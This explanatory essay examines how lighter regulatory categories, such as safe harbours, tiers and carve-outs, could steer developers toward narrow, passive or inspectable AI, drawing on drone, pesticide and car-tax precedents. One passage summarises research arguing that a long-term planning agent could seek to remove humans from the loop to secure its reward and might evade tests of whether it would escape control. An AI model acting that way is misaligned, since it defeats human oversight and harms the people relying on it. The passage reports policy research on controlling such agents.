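# Using regulatory categories to steer AI toward safer designs

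## What does it mean to steer AI design with a regulatory category?

Governments usually sort products into regulatory categories, which are classes that the law defines by stated features, each with its own duties. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts heavy testing and documentation duties on software that screens job applicants and almost none on a spam filter. Firms often redesign a product so that it falls into a category with lighter duties, and some people who work on AI policy want to use this response deliberately. They would lighten the rules for AI systems that do only a few things, that wait for a person's instructions, that do not pursue goals by themselves or that outsiders can inspect, and they expect that developers would then build more of them. A category with lighter duties for this purpose is a favoured category.

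Consumer drones are a simple example of this response. In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone that weighed 249 grams. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes hobbyists register drones above 250 grams. In the EU, the pilot of a 249-gram drone needs no certificate, while the pilot of a drone in the next class up must take online training and pass an exam, according to the EU aviation safety agency's guide *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*. DJI publicly explained the weight as a safety choice, since a light drone does less damage when it falls, but it also wrote of the regulators' lowest-risk class that "we took that as a challenge". For Japan, which had its own rules for very light drones, DJI built a separate 199-gram version, according to The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini was designed for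 safety, DJI says* (2019). If 249 grams had been purely a safety target, Japanese customers would have got the same drone as everyone else.

The FAA attached a duty to a drone's weight and left the design to DJI. A boundary like this is a notch, a point where a tiny change in a product causes a jump in its tax or duties. DJI had a strong reason to shave two grams off a 251-gram drone and much less reason to shave two grams off any other. Weight is also a proxy, the measurable feature that a rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to reduce, which here is injury to people on the ground. DJI's engineers designed to the proxy, which does not by itself show that the harm fell.

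### Side effect and aim

In 2015 the FAA convened manufacturers (including DJI), retailers, pilots' groups and police chiefs, and asked them which drones owners should have to register. The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) records that they wanted to link a drone to its owner after an accident, and to exempt drones too light to pose much risk. Lighter drone designs were an unintended side effect of the resulting 250-gram threshold.

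The US Environmental Protection Agency's reduced-risk programme aimed from the start to encourage the development and use of pesticides with lower risk than the existing alternatives, a goal set out in *PRN 97-3* (1997), the agency's notice to pesticide companies. The main reward is faster registration. In fiscal years 1995 and 1996, a new conventional pesticide took 38 months on average to register, while one with reduced-risk status took 14. The agency attributes only part of this gap to the faster review.

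The AI proposals are the same kind of policy as the pesticide programme. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) writes that strict standards for the most dangerous systems can "channel AI development toward safer alternatives".

Firms respond to the duties a category imposes, whatever the motive behind them, so a category that only sorts existing products and one meant to steer design look alike to them. For the regulator, a line that only sorts needs to be roughly right about what is already on the market, while a line meant to steer has to stay right after engineers have spent years designing toward it. The 250-gram threshold for drones drifted from sorting toward steering. According to DJI, the FAA meant it only for registration, but other countries soon used it for many other drone rules. That raised the reward for staying under a number that the task force had settled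 in three days of meetings, with no time, by its own account, for in-depth analysis.

Steering with a category also differs from mandating a design. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires firms to build privacy into their systems from the design stage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would extend this idea to AI agents by requiring firms to use technical means to limit what the agents can decide. Firms cannot opt out of such mandates, whereas a favoured category still lets a developer build a different design if it accepts the full duties.

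### The forms that lighter treatment takes

Regulators have several ways to make one category more attractive than its neighbour:

- Exemption, where the product escapes a duty altogether. A hobbyist in the United States need not register a drone of 250 grams or less.
- A lower tier, where the product stays under the rules but with fewer duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would require safety audits for a system that is strong in one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and formal proof of safety for a system that is strong in all three.
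- A safe harbour, which shields a product or firm from a heavier duty or liability if it meets stated conditions. Aguirre would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable, which means liable for harm even without fault, and would leave developers of weak, narrow or passive systems under the ordinary fault-based rules.
- Lower tax. Several European countries tax new cars by their official CO2 emissions, so the buyer of a cleaner model pays less.
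- Faster approval, as in the EPA's pesticide programme.

Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, so the two AI examples in this list do not come from independent sources.

### What the AI proposals would reward

A narrow system is an AI system that its developers designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks. The usual example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but does nothing else. The opposite of narrowness is generality. The Future of Life Institute defines strong generality by a wide scope of application, success at tasks for which the developers never specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, meets this definition. A narrow system can still be very powerful, and it can be dangerous. Aguirre would put an expert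 virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

A passive system acts only when a person asks it to, then returns an answer and stops. "Tool AI" usually means passive AI that people use and direct, as opposed to AI that pursues goals by itself. Aguirre has in mind a general and highly capable "oracle" that answers questions and is largely incapable of independent action. The Future of Life Institute uses the term more broadly, for any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk. Under that definition, even a fully autonomous general system would count as a tool if its maker could prove mathematically that it stayed under control. "Tool" then describes the strength of the evidence that a system can be controlled, not the system's design, so it matters which sense a proposal uses.

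Agency is harder to define. An agentic system pursues goals over many steps and acts with little human direction. It might book a trip, for example, where a passive system would suggest an itinerary. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) separate agency, which is what a system can do, from autonomy, which is how much it acts without human involvement. People often treat the two as one. An assistant with access to a company's bank account has considerable agency even if a manager approves each payment. A thermostat can run for years with nobody involved, but it has almost no agency. The less a human is around to catch errors, the more tightly the developer has to limit what the system can do. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises legal definitions of agency as too broad, because they cover any AI whose makers describe it as thinking, and also too narrow, because they miss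 the engineering decisions about tools and permissions that determine the real risk.

A passive system can become agentic without any change to its underlying model. Adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act repeatedly, can turn a chatbot that answers questions into a system that runs code and sends emails for hours.

A model can be open to inspection because people can understand how it works or because auditors can access its internals. A person can directly follow the workings of an interpretable model, such as a credit scorecard on which each answer adds or subtracts a known number of points. Nobody can follow a large neural network that way, so developers often offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards and that may not match what the model computed. An auditor who can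 examine a model's internals learns more than one who can only query it, and the Future of Life Institute's audits would include both kinds of testing. But access does not guarantee understanding. The question for a regulator is whether anyone can credibly show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose inner workings are public.

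### Why the idea appeals where developers must prove safety

Lighter categories are most useful where the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Drug companies must show regulators that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and the Future of Life Institute and Aguirre want the same rule for advanced AI. A developer would typically submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

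Proving safety costs money whether or not the product is dangerous. Suppose a small firm has written a program that flags likely errors in hospital prescriptions, and expects to earn $2 million from it. If the safety case costs $3 million, the firm drops the program, however safe it is, and patients don't benefit from it. If the regulator opens a route for narrow systems that costs $500,000, the program reaches hospitals and the requirements for other systems stay the same. Demanding less proof from everybody could also get the program to hospitals, but it would let dangerous systems through too.

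Losses of this kind do seem to happen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law, which targeted risk-taking on Wall Street. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or lines of credit. The banks reported this themselves and had an interest in the answer. The article also cites a warning that people often claim, without substantiated evidence, that regulation will "kill innovation", so the size of these losses is uncertain.

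The lighter route is better justified by some designs being easier to assess than by the money it saves firms. A tester can cover a fair share of what a program with one job will ever do, but cannot do so for an agent that can attempt anything. A shorter safety case for the narrow program might therefore give the public as much assurance as a very long one for the agent.

Aguirre goes further and holds that good regulation changes the direction of innovation, not its amount. That can only be true if the safer design does most of what customers wanted from the riskier one. He believes it does, and that humanity could have almost everything it wants from AI without building autonomous general systems. Where the safer design falls short, developers will accept the heavier regulation or build nothing.

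Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer would still have to make an affirmative case that its system is weak, narrow or passive before the safe harbour applied. This is less to prove than safety in general, but someone has to be able to judge the case.

### Three tests for a favoured category

Three questions decide whether a favoured category is worth having:

1. Does the category change what firms build?
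2. Is the favoured design safer?
3. Can the regulator check that a product belongs in the category?

Even if many products qualify for a regulatory category, it hasn't steered design if firms would have made the same products anyway. By September 1997, about four years after the EPA issued its interim criteria, companies had sent in 39 submissions for reduced-risk status, of which the agency had accepted 22 and registered 14. These counts are weak evidence that the category changed what firms built, because a new pesticide takes many years to develop and most of the 14 were probably in the laboratory before the incentive existed. DJI's Japanese drone is much better evidence, because the company made two versions of one product for two sets of rules.

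It can be hard to establish that a design is safer. A 249-gram drone hits a person with less energy than a heavier one. But *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It* (Murison, 2019) reports that, to get under the weight limit for registration, DJI gave up the obstacle detection that many of its other drones had, and a drone that cannot detect a wall is presumably more likely to fly into one. The EPA's procedure handles this problem better than a weight limit can. The agency's *Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program* explains that a pesticide gets reduced-risk status for one particular use, because the alternatives differ from use to use. In the 1990s, one of the agency's grounds for refusal was that a product was unlikely to displace riskier ones. This standard is demanding but sensible, since a safer product reduces no risk if nobody switches to it.

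Such care requires the EPA to have a committee that hears the applicant, questions its technical staff and votes. By contrast, anyone with a good scale can check a drone, and the FAA's task force chose weight partly because it is easy to understand and apply. The task force's calculation left out propeller injuries and collisions with aircraft, for lack of data. Even weight can be hard to judge near the limit. DJI's specification for the Mini 5 Pro is 249.9 grams, give or take 4, as DroneDJ's *Does DJI Mini 5 Pro drone actually weigh under 250 grams?* (2025) pointed out, so some buyers may own a drone that is over the 250-gram limit.

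For AI, the closest equivalent to weight is the amount of computation that goes into a system, which Aguirre calls a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk. Narrowness and passivity have no comparable unit of measurement. A customer can connect a model to a scaffold that lets it take actions the day after an inspector confirms that it only answers questions.

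## Which proposals would lighten the rules for narrow or non-agentic AI?

Many people who write about AI policy praise narrow or tool-like AI, but few of their proposals would lighten the rules for building it. Most would only restrict the opposite kind of system. Banning one design pushes developers toward others, but it doesn't help the small firm with the prescription checker, because its safety case costs as much as before. Aguirre's proposal is the most detailed of those that would lighten the rules.

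### Aguirre's liability scheme

Aguirre starts with liability because legislators can change it faster than they can set up a regulator. The EU took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and he doubts that there is that much time. His scheme has five parts:

1. A statute declares that building or running AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable is "abnormally dangerous". US law already takes a similar view of transporting explosives, petrol and radioactive waste.
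2. Whoever creates or hosts such a system becomes strictly, jointly and severally liable for the harm it does. End users do not.
3. Executives and board members become personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.
4. Judges get explicit power to halt the training or running of a system that endangers the public.
5. A developer can return to ordinary liability by qualifying for a safe harbour.

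Ordinary liability in the United States depends on fault, so an injured person has to show that a particular company was careless, which is hard when nobody understands why the model did what it did. Under strict liability, the person only has to show that the system caused the harm, as with the owner of a tiger that bites someone. Joint and several liability makes each responsible company liable for the full damages, and the companies then have to divide the cost among themselves.

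Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a start-up turns it into an agent that manages a power company's operations, and the agent causes a blackout that costs $90 million. Under fault-based rules, the victims might prove carelessness only against the start-up, which has $5 million. Under strict, joint and several liability, they could collect all $90 million from the laboratory. The laboratory would then care who builds agents on its model and have a good reason to sell a model that qualifies for a safe harbour.

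Any one of these conditions is enough to qualify:

- The system is weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- The system is narrow.
- The system is passive, "even under modest modification".
- The developer used little computing power, at least ten times less than Aguirre's absolute caps. That allows at most 10²⁶ operations in training and 10¹⁹ operations per second in use.
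- The developer can guarantee that the system is safe, secure and controllable, either by proof or by a risk analysis that shows a negligible level of expected harm.

To claim the computing-power harbour, a developer need only supply credible estimates. The other harbours require a safety case approved by a government agency or an auditor it has credentialed. Aguirre would leave the exact definitions of "narrow" and "passive" to standards that company consortia write with non-profits and government agencies, so firms that want the lighter treatment would help decide which systems qualify.

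Under the scheme, a system that is general, expert and autonomous carries strict liability, and one that lacks even one of these properties carries ordinary liability. Removing a second property makes the safe harbour easier to claim but doesn't reduce liability further. A developer would therefore give up whichever property its customers value least. For a company that sells answers, that is probably autonomy. A company that sells software to replace office workers would rather give up generality, perhaps by offering one agent for invoices and another for payroll.

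Whether chatbots qualify depends on the words "even under modest modification". A customer can put a scaffold around a chatbot that only answers questions, so that it also takes actions. If a scaffold counts as a modest modification, few of today's leading chatbots would qualify. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately weakening a model's ability to plan, or building systems that avoid questions about taking action.

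Developers often distil a large model by training a small one on its output. The small model can take little compute to train yet be nearly as good at some tasks. Aguirre would add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, so distillation would not bring a product under the limit.

A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, stricter liability rules add little deterrence. For a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, the safe harbour might be worth almost nothing to the company, because it would be bankrupt with or without it. Personal liability for executives fills part of this gap. Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and he would gradually replace it with licensing. The safe harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems would then become lighter tiers of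 regulation.

### The tiers of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute published a set of such tiers in February 2025, a month before the essay. Under these tiers, a regulator would count how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. Aguirre's appendix uses the same triggers and the same duties before training, but different duties before deployment.

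| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment: Future of Life Institute | Duty before deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including tests with access to the internals | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level | Approved safety case with the same kind of limit, plus independent audits |
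| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Formal verification that the system meets requirements such as controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets similar requirements, plus alignment with human values |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

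The Future of Life Institute compares the RT-2 duty to US nuclear regulation, which it says allows a plant only if experts approve a company study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. RT-3 is much harder to satisfy because it requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties. Aguirre writes that people can do this today for quite short programs and simple properties. The institute expects AI to make such proofs much easier soon. Until then, its version of RT-3 amounts to a ban, and its step from RT-2 to RT-3 is far larger than any other.

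Unlike the liability scheme, the tiers give a developer lighter rules for each property it gives up. They also give narrow systems less relief than the institute's rhetoric suggests. A narrow system that is better than any human at its task falls in RT-1, and under the institute's version, national authorities would have to audit it in every country where people can use it. For a free research tool on the internet, that could mean dozens of audits. Aguirre's version ties the RT-1 duty to risk and use, so it could impose no duty on the same tool.

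### Sorting real systems into the tiers

The Future of Life Institute gives AlphaFold a score of one, which puts it in RT-1, because it is strong only in intelligence. The institute also gives a score of one to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which was very general but inaccurate and poor at reasoning. It puts OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, in RT-2 because o3 was general and answered science questions at PhD level.

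One of the other examples is less straightforward. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2 with o3 even though it only plays games. The institute seems to have counted MuZero as general because one learning method could master many games. A regulator who looked only at what each trained copy can do would call it narrow and put it in RT-1.

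The same lists rate a self-driving car as strong in autonomy and weak in generality. They don't rate its intelligence, which counts as strong if a system matches a human expert at the tasks it does best. A manufacturer would therefore move its car from RT-1 to the stricter RT-2 by improving it until it drove as well as a skilled driver. The RT-2 duty, a numerical limit on the risk of major harm, is reasonable for cars, but it is odd for better driving to trigger it. Aguirre's liability scheme avoids this problem because a car is narrow however well it drives. He would leave it under the considerable regulation that cars already face.

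A frontier agent from 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is general, reaches expert level at its best tasks and can work through long tasks with tools. It scores three, which puts it in RT-3. If its training took more than 10²⁷ operations, it goes into RT-4 regardless of its design.

Suppose OpenAI sold the same model only as a chatbot, with no tools. The Future of Life Institute counts a system's autonomy as strong if it "is able to perform" many-step tasks without significant human oversight, so the chatbot arguably drops to RT-2. Aguirre adds "or can easily be made to perform", which would keep it in RT-3. Aguirre's rules would require official approval of its safety plan before training and a safety case that guarantees bounded risk, while the institute's would require only registration and an approved risk assessment.

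Both documents also list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. But in 2023, a program called AutoGPT was already chaining GPT-4 calls to pursue a goal on a person's computer without the person's intervention. Either this did not work well enough or was not easy enough to count under Aguirre's definition, or the list is wrong. What counts as "significant" oversight is also open to dispute. A user who clicks "approve" every twenty minutes without reading what the agent has done is technically overseeing it.

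### Proposals that restrict agents and leave other AI alone

In 2023, some researchers who study the harms of algorithms suggested that society could agree on a threshold of agency above which the law could forbid deploying a system in certain critical sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They did not say where the threshold should lie, and they called for new ways to measure agency. *Position* (2025) proposes a basis for regulation that is easier to count than agency. It would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, instead of by the computing power behind them.

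The sector threshold doesn't lighten any duty for a less agentic product, but it reserves some large markets for such products, which may be worth more to a developer than a shorter safety case. A company that wanted to sell to hospitals would have to keep its product below the threshold. But the threshold doesn't depend on how narrow a system is. Google has used AI that learns by trial and error to control the cooling of its data centres. A similar system in a power station would do only one job, but with little human involvement, so it might well exceed the threshold. Aguirre would give it a safe harbour.

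Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), proposed a stricter rule for a smaller class, long-term planning agents, which plan over a long period far more effectively than humans do. Their argument starts with an agent whose goal is to maximise a reward that its operators might at some point withhold. If the agent can plan well enough, it has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it gets the opportunity, because it will get more reward if they can no longer withhold it.

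In their view, testing is unlikely to reveal this. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, says that testers may have to give a system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They would also introduce mandatory reporting and stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

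This core proposal only adds restrictions, so a developer of a passive or short-sighted system gains nothing from it except freedom from the ban. The argument about testing also affects Aguirre's last safe harbour, the one for systems that are demonstrably controllable. If Cohen and colleagues are right, a risk analysis based on tests can't show that a powerful long-term planner is safe, and such a system could qualify for that harbour only with a proof. Their argument doesn't apply to the harbours for weak or passive systems, because those systems don't plan far ahead.

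*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the staff of the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. By superintelligence, its supporters mean AI that is far more intelligent than humans. The plan has four conditions:

- No AI improves other AI.
- No AI can break out of its environment.
- No AI is "unbounded", meaning that its makers cannot delimit in advance what it can do.
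- No AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

The introduction to *A Narrow Path* describes most AI development as beneficial, and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI spent part of a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, on the benefits of narrow AI. However, the plan's conditions limit what anyone may build and don't reduce duties for systems that stay well inside those limits. Aguirre contrasts the plan's categorical prohibitions with his own graduated restrictions. He would also endorse the plan, which would route all frontier development through one international body, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own proposal. The plan's rule about unbounded AI could still help narrow developers indirectly, because it's easier to establish in advance the limits of what a single-purpose program can do.

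### A treaty with exceptions for narrow AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines a much lower ceiling on training compute with some relief from the rules. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each training run. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without approval.

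Scher and colleagues' ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap. It would rule out a new training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, so they use computing power as a proxy.

Two articles of the treaty favour narrow AI. One lets the treaty's technical body grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A developer with a carve-out could train above the ceiling under supervision, or expect approval in the monitored band. The other article restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but leaves work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, "permitted and encouraged".

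Most developers of narrow AI might never need an exemption. Aguirre reports that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did, and that no system trained by March 2025 had reached 10²⁷ operations. So GPT-4 used fewer than 10²⁷ operations and AlphaFold fewer than 10²², which puts AlphaFold below even the monitored band. A limit on computing power can therefore favour many narrow systems without a definition of "narrow".

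Self-driving cars show the limits of this approach. Driving is nominally one task, but Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world before it's reliable enough to be safe. Acquiring that knowledge may take a large training run, and the resulting model may be less narrow than the product's name suggests. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues allow exceptions above the ceiling. They would have to trust the technical body to notice if a carmaker's model turned out to be good at much more than driving.

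The carve-outs are a weaker incentive than Aguirre's safe harbours because they're discretionary. A carmaker would have to plan its training run without knowing whether the director-general would approve, and the United States and China could each veto the decision. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Although it uses the word "encouraged", it offers no money or further legal relief.

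The boundary for research would also be hard to police, because a chemist's cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model might work for chatbots too. A division of the technical body would decide whether such a finding "advances general cognitive capabilities". Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty covering only machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, might encourage researchers to invent other kinds of AI that it doesn't cover and race ahead.

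### Two proposals from July 2026

Two documents from July 2026 continue the restrictive pattern. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agentic systems, including least privilege (an agent gets no more access than its task needs), traceable identity and interruptibility. The principles are recommendations, not law, but following them makes agents more work to build, which tilts firms slightly toward passive products.

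The other is an essay by six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, both known for the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would slow down the most advanced systems, and developers of narrow AI might gain a little from weaker competition. Kokotajlo told Axios that the aim is to give society more time to prepare.

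### Objections to sorting AI by type

Some critics think tools need no special category. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and says this doesn't require drastic policy interventions. If that's right, a lighter rule for tool AI would reward developers for building what they would have built anyway. The argument relies partly on the essay's explicit predictions about the foreseeable future. An agent that works for hours on its own is harder to see as an ordinary tool than a chatbot is.

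Others object to changing the rules first. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents*, governments need to be able to see what agents are doing before they settle on special rules or liability regimes for them. One step would be to give each agent an ID before deployment, as Alan Chan, Noam Kolt (who also co-wrote the *Science* article) and colleagues have proposed. Aguirre, by contrast, wants to change liability first. His scheme could still use the IDs, because under strict liability victims don't have to prove carelessness but do have to prove which system caused the harm.

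The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would base the rules on the type of work rather than the type of system. It is concerned about AI that automates AI research, and it wants policies that barely slow the spread of existing AI, don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage and don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The last criterion counts against tiers like the Future of Life Institute's, under which national authorities would decide which advanced systems may exist.

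Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post about the same recommendations, describes what should happen if such research became too dangerous. The government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Like a favoured category, this steers developers with rewards, but the rewards depend on what a company works on. Somebody would still have to decide which research is risky, but not whether a model is narrow or passive. The post leaves open whether slowing research would do more good than harm, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

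## When does a lighter rule change what gets built?

A lighter rule changes a product only if the developer gains more from the lighter duties than it loses by changing the design. It gains the saving in compliance cost. It loses whatever customers would have paid for the features it gives up, and it pays once for the redesign. So a developer switches when:

saving in compliance cost > value lost + cost of redesign

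Suppose a firm sells hospitals a general assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and checks prescriptions. As in the earlier example, the full safety case costs $3 million and the lighter route for a program that only checks prescriptions costs $500,000, which saves $2.5 million. If hospitals would pay $1 million less for the narrower product over its lifetime, and rebuilding the product costs $800,000, the firm switches and gains $700,000. If hospitals mainly wanted the letters and would pay $4 million less, the firm keeps the general assistant and pays for the full safety case.

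A competitor that already sells only a prescription checker also saves $2.5 million, but its product stays the same. The category steers only firms whose cost of switching is above zero but below $2.5 million.

### Thresholds and smooth schedules

Many regulated features come in degrees, so a developer also chooses how far to move. Suppose that crossing a threshold costs a developer 100, and that each unit of the regulated feature is worth 2 to its customers. If a design is 30 units above the threshold, its developer loses 60 by moving down to it but avoids the cost of 100, for a net gain of 40. If the design is 60 units above, moving would lose 120 to save 100, so the developer leaves it alone. Moving is worthwhile only for designs less than 50 units above the threshold. Products then cluster at the threshold, which economists call bunching, and leave a gap just above it. The designs furthest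 above the threshold, which may be the most harmful, don't change.

A smooth schedule charges a little for every unit. Suppose, more realistically, that the first unit a developer cuts costs it 0.1, the second 0.2, and so on. A charge of 1 per unit then makes every developer cut about ten units, because the eleventh would cost more than the charge. Now suppose the rule is a threshold instead, and getting under it is worth 100. With the same costs, a developer whose design is 44 units above the line cuts all 44, and the last one costs 4.4. A developer 45 units above the line cuts none, not even the one that would cost 0.1. If each unit does harm worth 1, the threshold makes some developers cut far too much and leaves others cutting nothing.

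Changing requirements in several small steps is closer to a smooth schedule than changing them in one large step. But a smooth schedule needs a unit of measurement, and narrowness has none, so a favoured category for narrow AI would almost certainly have a sharp cutoff.

### How carmakers responded to thresholds

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which dates from 1978, rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. Under the current rates, the tax is $4,500 on a car that gets 14.5 miles per gallon (mpg) and $5,400 on one that gets 14.4. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, examined the digit after the decimal point in the fuel economy ratings of taxed cars. The tax changes at .5, so without it about as many models should end in .4 as in .5. Between 1991 and 2009, ratings ended in .4 for 99 models and in .5 for 150. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.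 The pattern did not appear among cars too efficient to be taxed, or among light trucks, which are exempt.

The top threshold had the largest effect. A car that reaches 22.5 mpg avoids both a $1,000 tax and the stigma of an official "gas guzzler" label. Of the models within 1 mpg of that line, 82% were above it, while a curve fitted to the rest of the market predicted 57%. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that over two-thirds of these models moved. But the gap between 82% and 57% means that about a quarter did, or 58% of those that would otherwise have fallen short.

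Models that sold well were more likely to fall on the favourable side of a tax threshold. The switching condition predicts this, since a maker pays for a modification once and saves tax on every car. Most exceptions were very expensive cars with low sales, whose buyers may hardly notice a few hundred dollars.

Canada provides a cleaner test, because its government surprised carmakers in March 2007 with taxes and rebates that also changed in steps. The 2007 models were already in production, so Sallee and Slemrod could compare 812 of them with their 2008 versions. Of the 46 that changed bracket, 41 moved to a better one. A general trend towards efficiency might explain some of this, but not why, among models that had been close to a better bracket and whose rating changed, 26 ended up just inside it and 3 just short of it.

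Carmakers settle the engine and body years before they know a car's exact rating, so late changes have to be small, such as adding a spoiler, using a slipperier lubricant or fitting panels under the car to smooth the airflow. Some manual cars have a "skip shift", which forces the driver from first gear into fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe manufacturers install it to reduce the tax, and drivers can buy kits meant to disable it. A driver who disables it presumably loses the fuel saving, but the car keeps its rating.

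Sallee and Slemrod also estimated that these late changes caused a net loss of $10.50 per car in the taxed range, whereas a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70. They assumed that the harm from extra fuel equals the tax's average rate of $800 per mpg. But a car 0.1 mpg short of a line saves tax at a rate of $8,000 per mpg by crossing it, while a change that stops short of the next line saves nothing. The estimate leaves out any effect of the tax on engines and bodies, and any benefit from a schedule that is simple to run and easy for buyers to notice.

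Boundaries between kinds of product also change designs. In 1985, when the Gas Guzzler Tax began to reach cars rated around 20 mpg, light trucks gained market share from cars among vehicles rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg. Sallee attributes this to makers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers created a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile raised taxes on cars far above those on panel trucks, panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats appeared there. A line between AI "assistants" and "agents" would be more like these boundaries than like a numerical cutoff such as 22.5 mpg.

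### When the sign flips

Even if a category does change designs, it reduces harm only when:

harm avoided through the proxy > harm added through features the rule doesn't measure

If each unit again does harm worth 1, moving the design that sits 30 units above the line down to the line avoids harm worth 30. The developer may drop a safety feature to get there, as DJI dropped obstacle detection to save weight. If losing the feature adds harm worth 10, the public is still 20 better off. If it adds harm worth 45, the public is 15 worse off, although the regulator's measure has improved by 30. The developer switches in both cases because it bears none of this harm.

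Japan's fuel economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars, show how an easier target can change what gets built. Under the schedule in force until 2009, the target fell from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 once a car weighed 1,520 kg. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10 kg groups and fitted a smooth curve to the groups that weren't at a threshold. They found 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government changed the thresholds in 2009, models bunched at the new ones.

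They estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kg. The figure is cautious because they assumed each of these models came from the weight class immediately below.

Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which the rules were meant to reduce. It also makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee calculate that an extra 110 kg adds about 0.022 percentage points to the chance that a car is involved in a death over its lifetime. At $9.3 million per life, that is a harm of $2,026 per car, with no fuel savings to offset it.

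With about 500,000 such cars sold each year, the annual cost is about $1 billion, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetimes of those cars. This is Ito and Sallee's back-of-the-envelope estimate. It multiplies a share of models by the number of cars sold, so it would be wrong if the heavier models sold unusually well or badly.

The rules as a whole can still save fuel. In a simulation of weight-based targets that every model had to meet, Ito and Sallee found that average fuel consumption fell by about 10% while average weight rose by 33 kg. A single target would also cost makers of heavy cars much more than makers of small cars, so some allowance for weight is worth having unless firms that beat the target can sell credits to firms that miss it. Such trading evens out the costs, and the allowance then only distorts designs.

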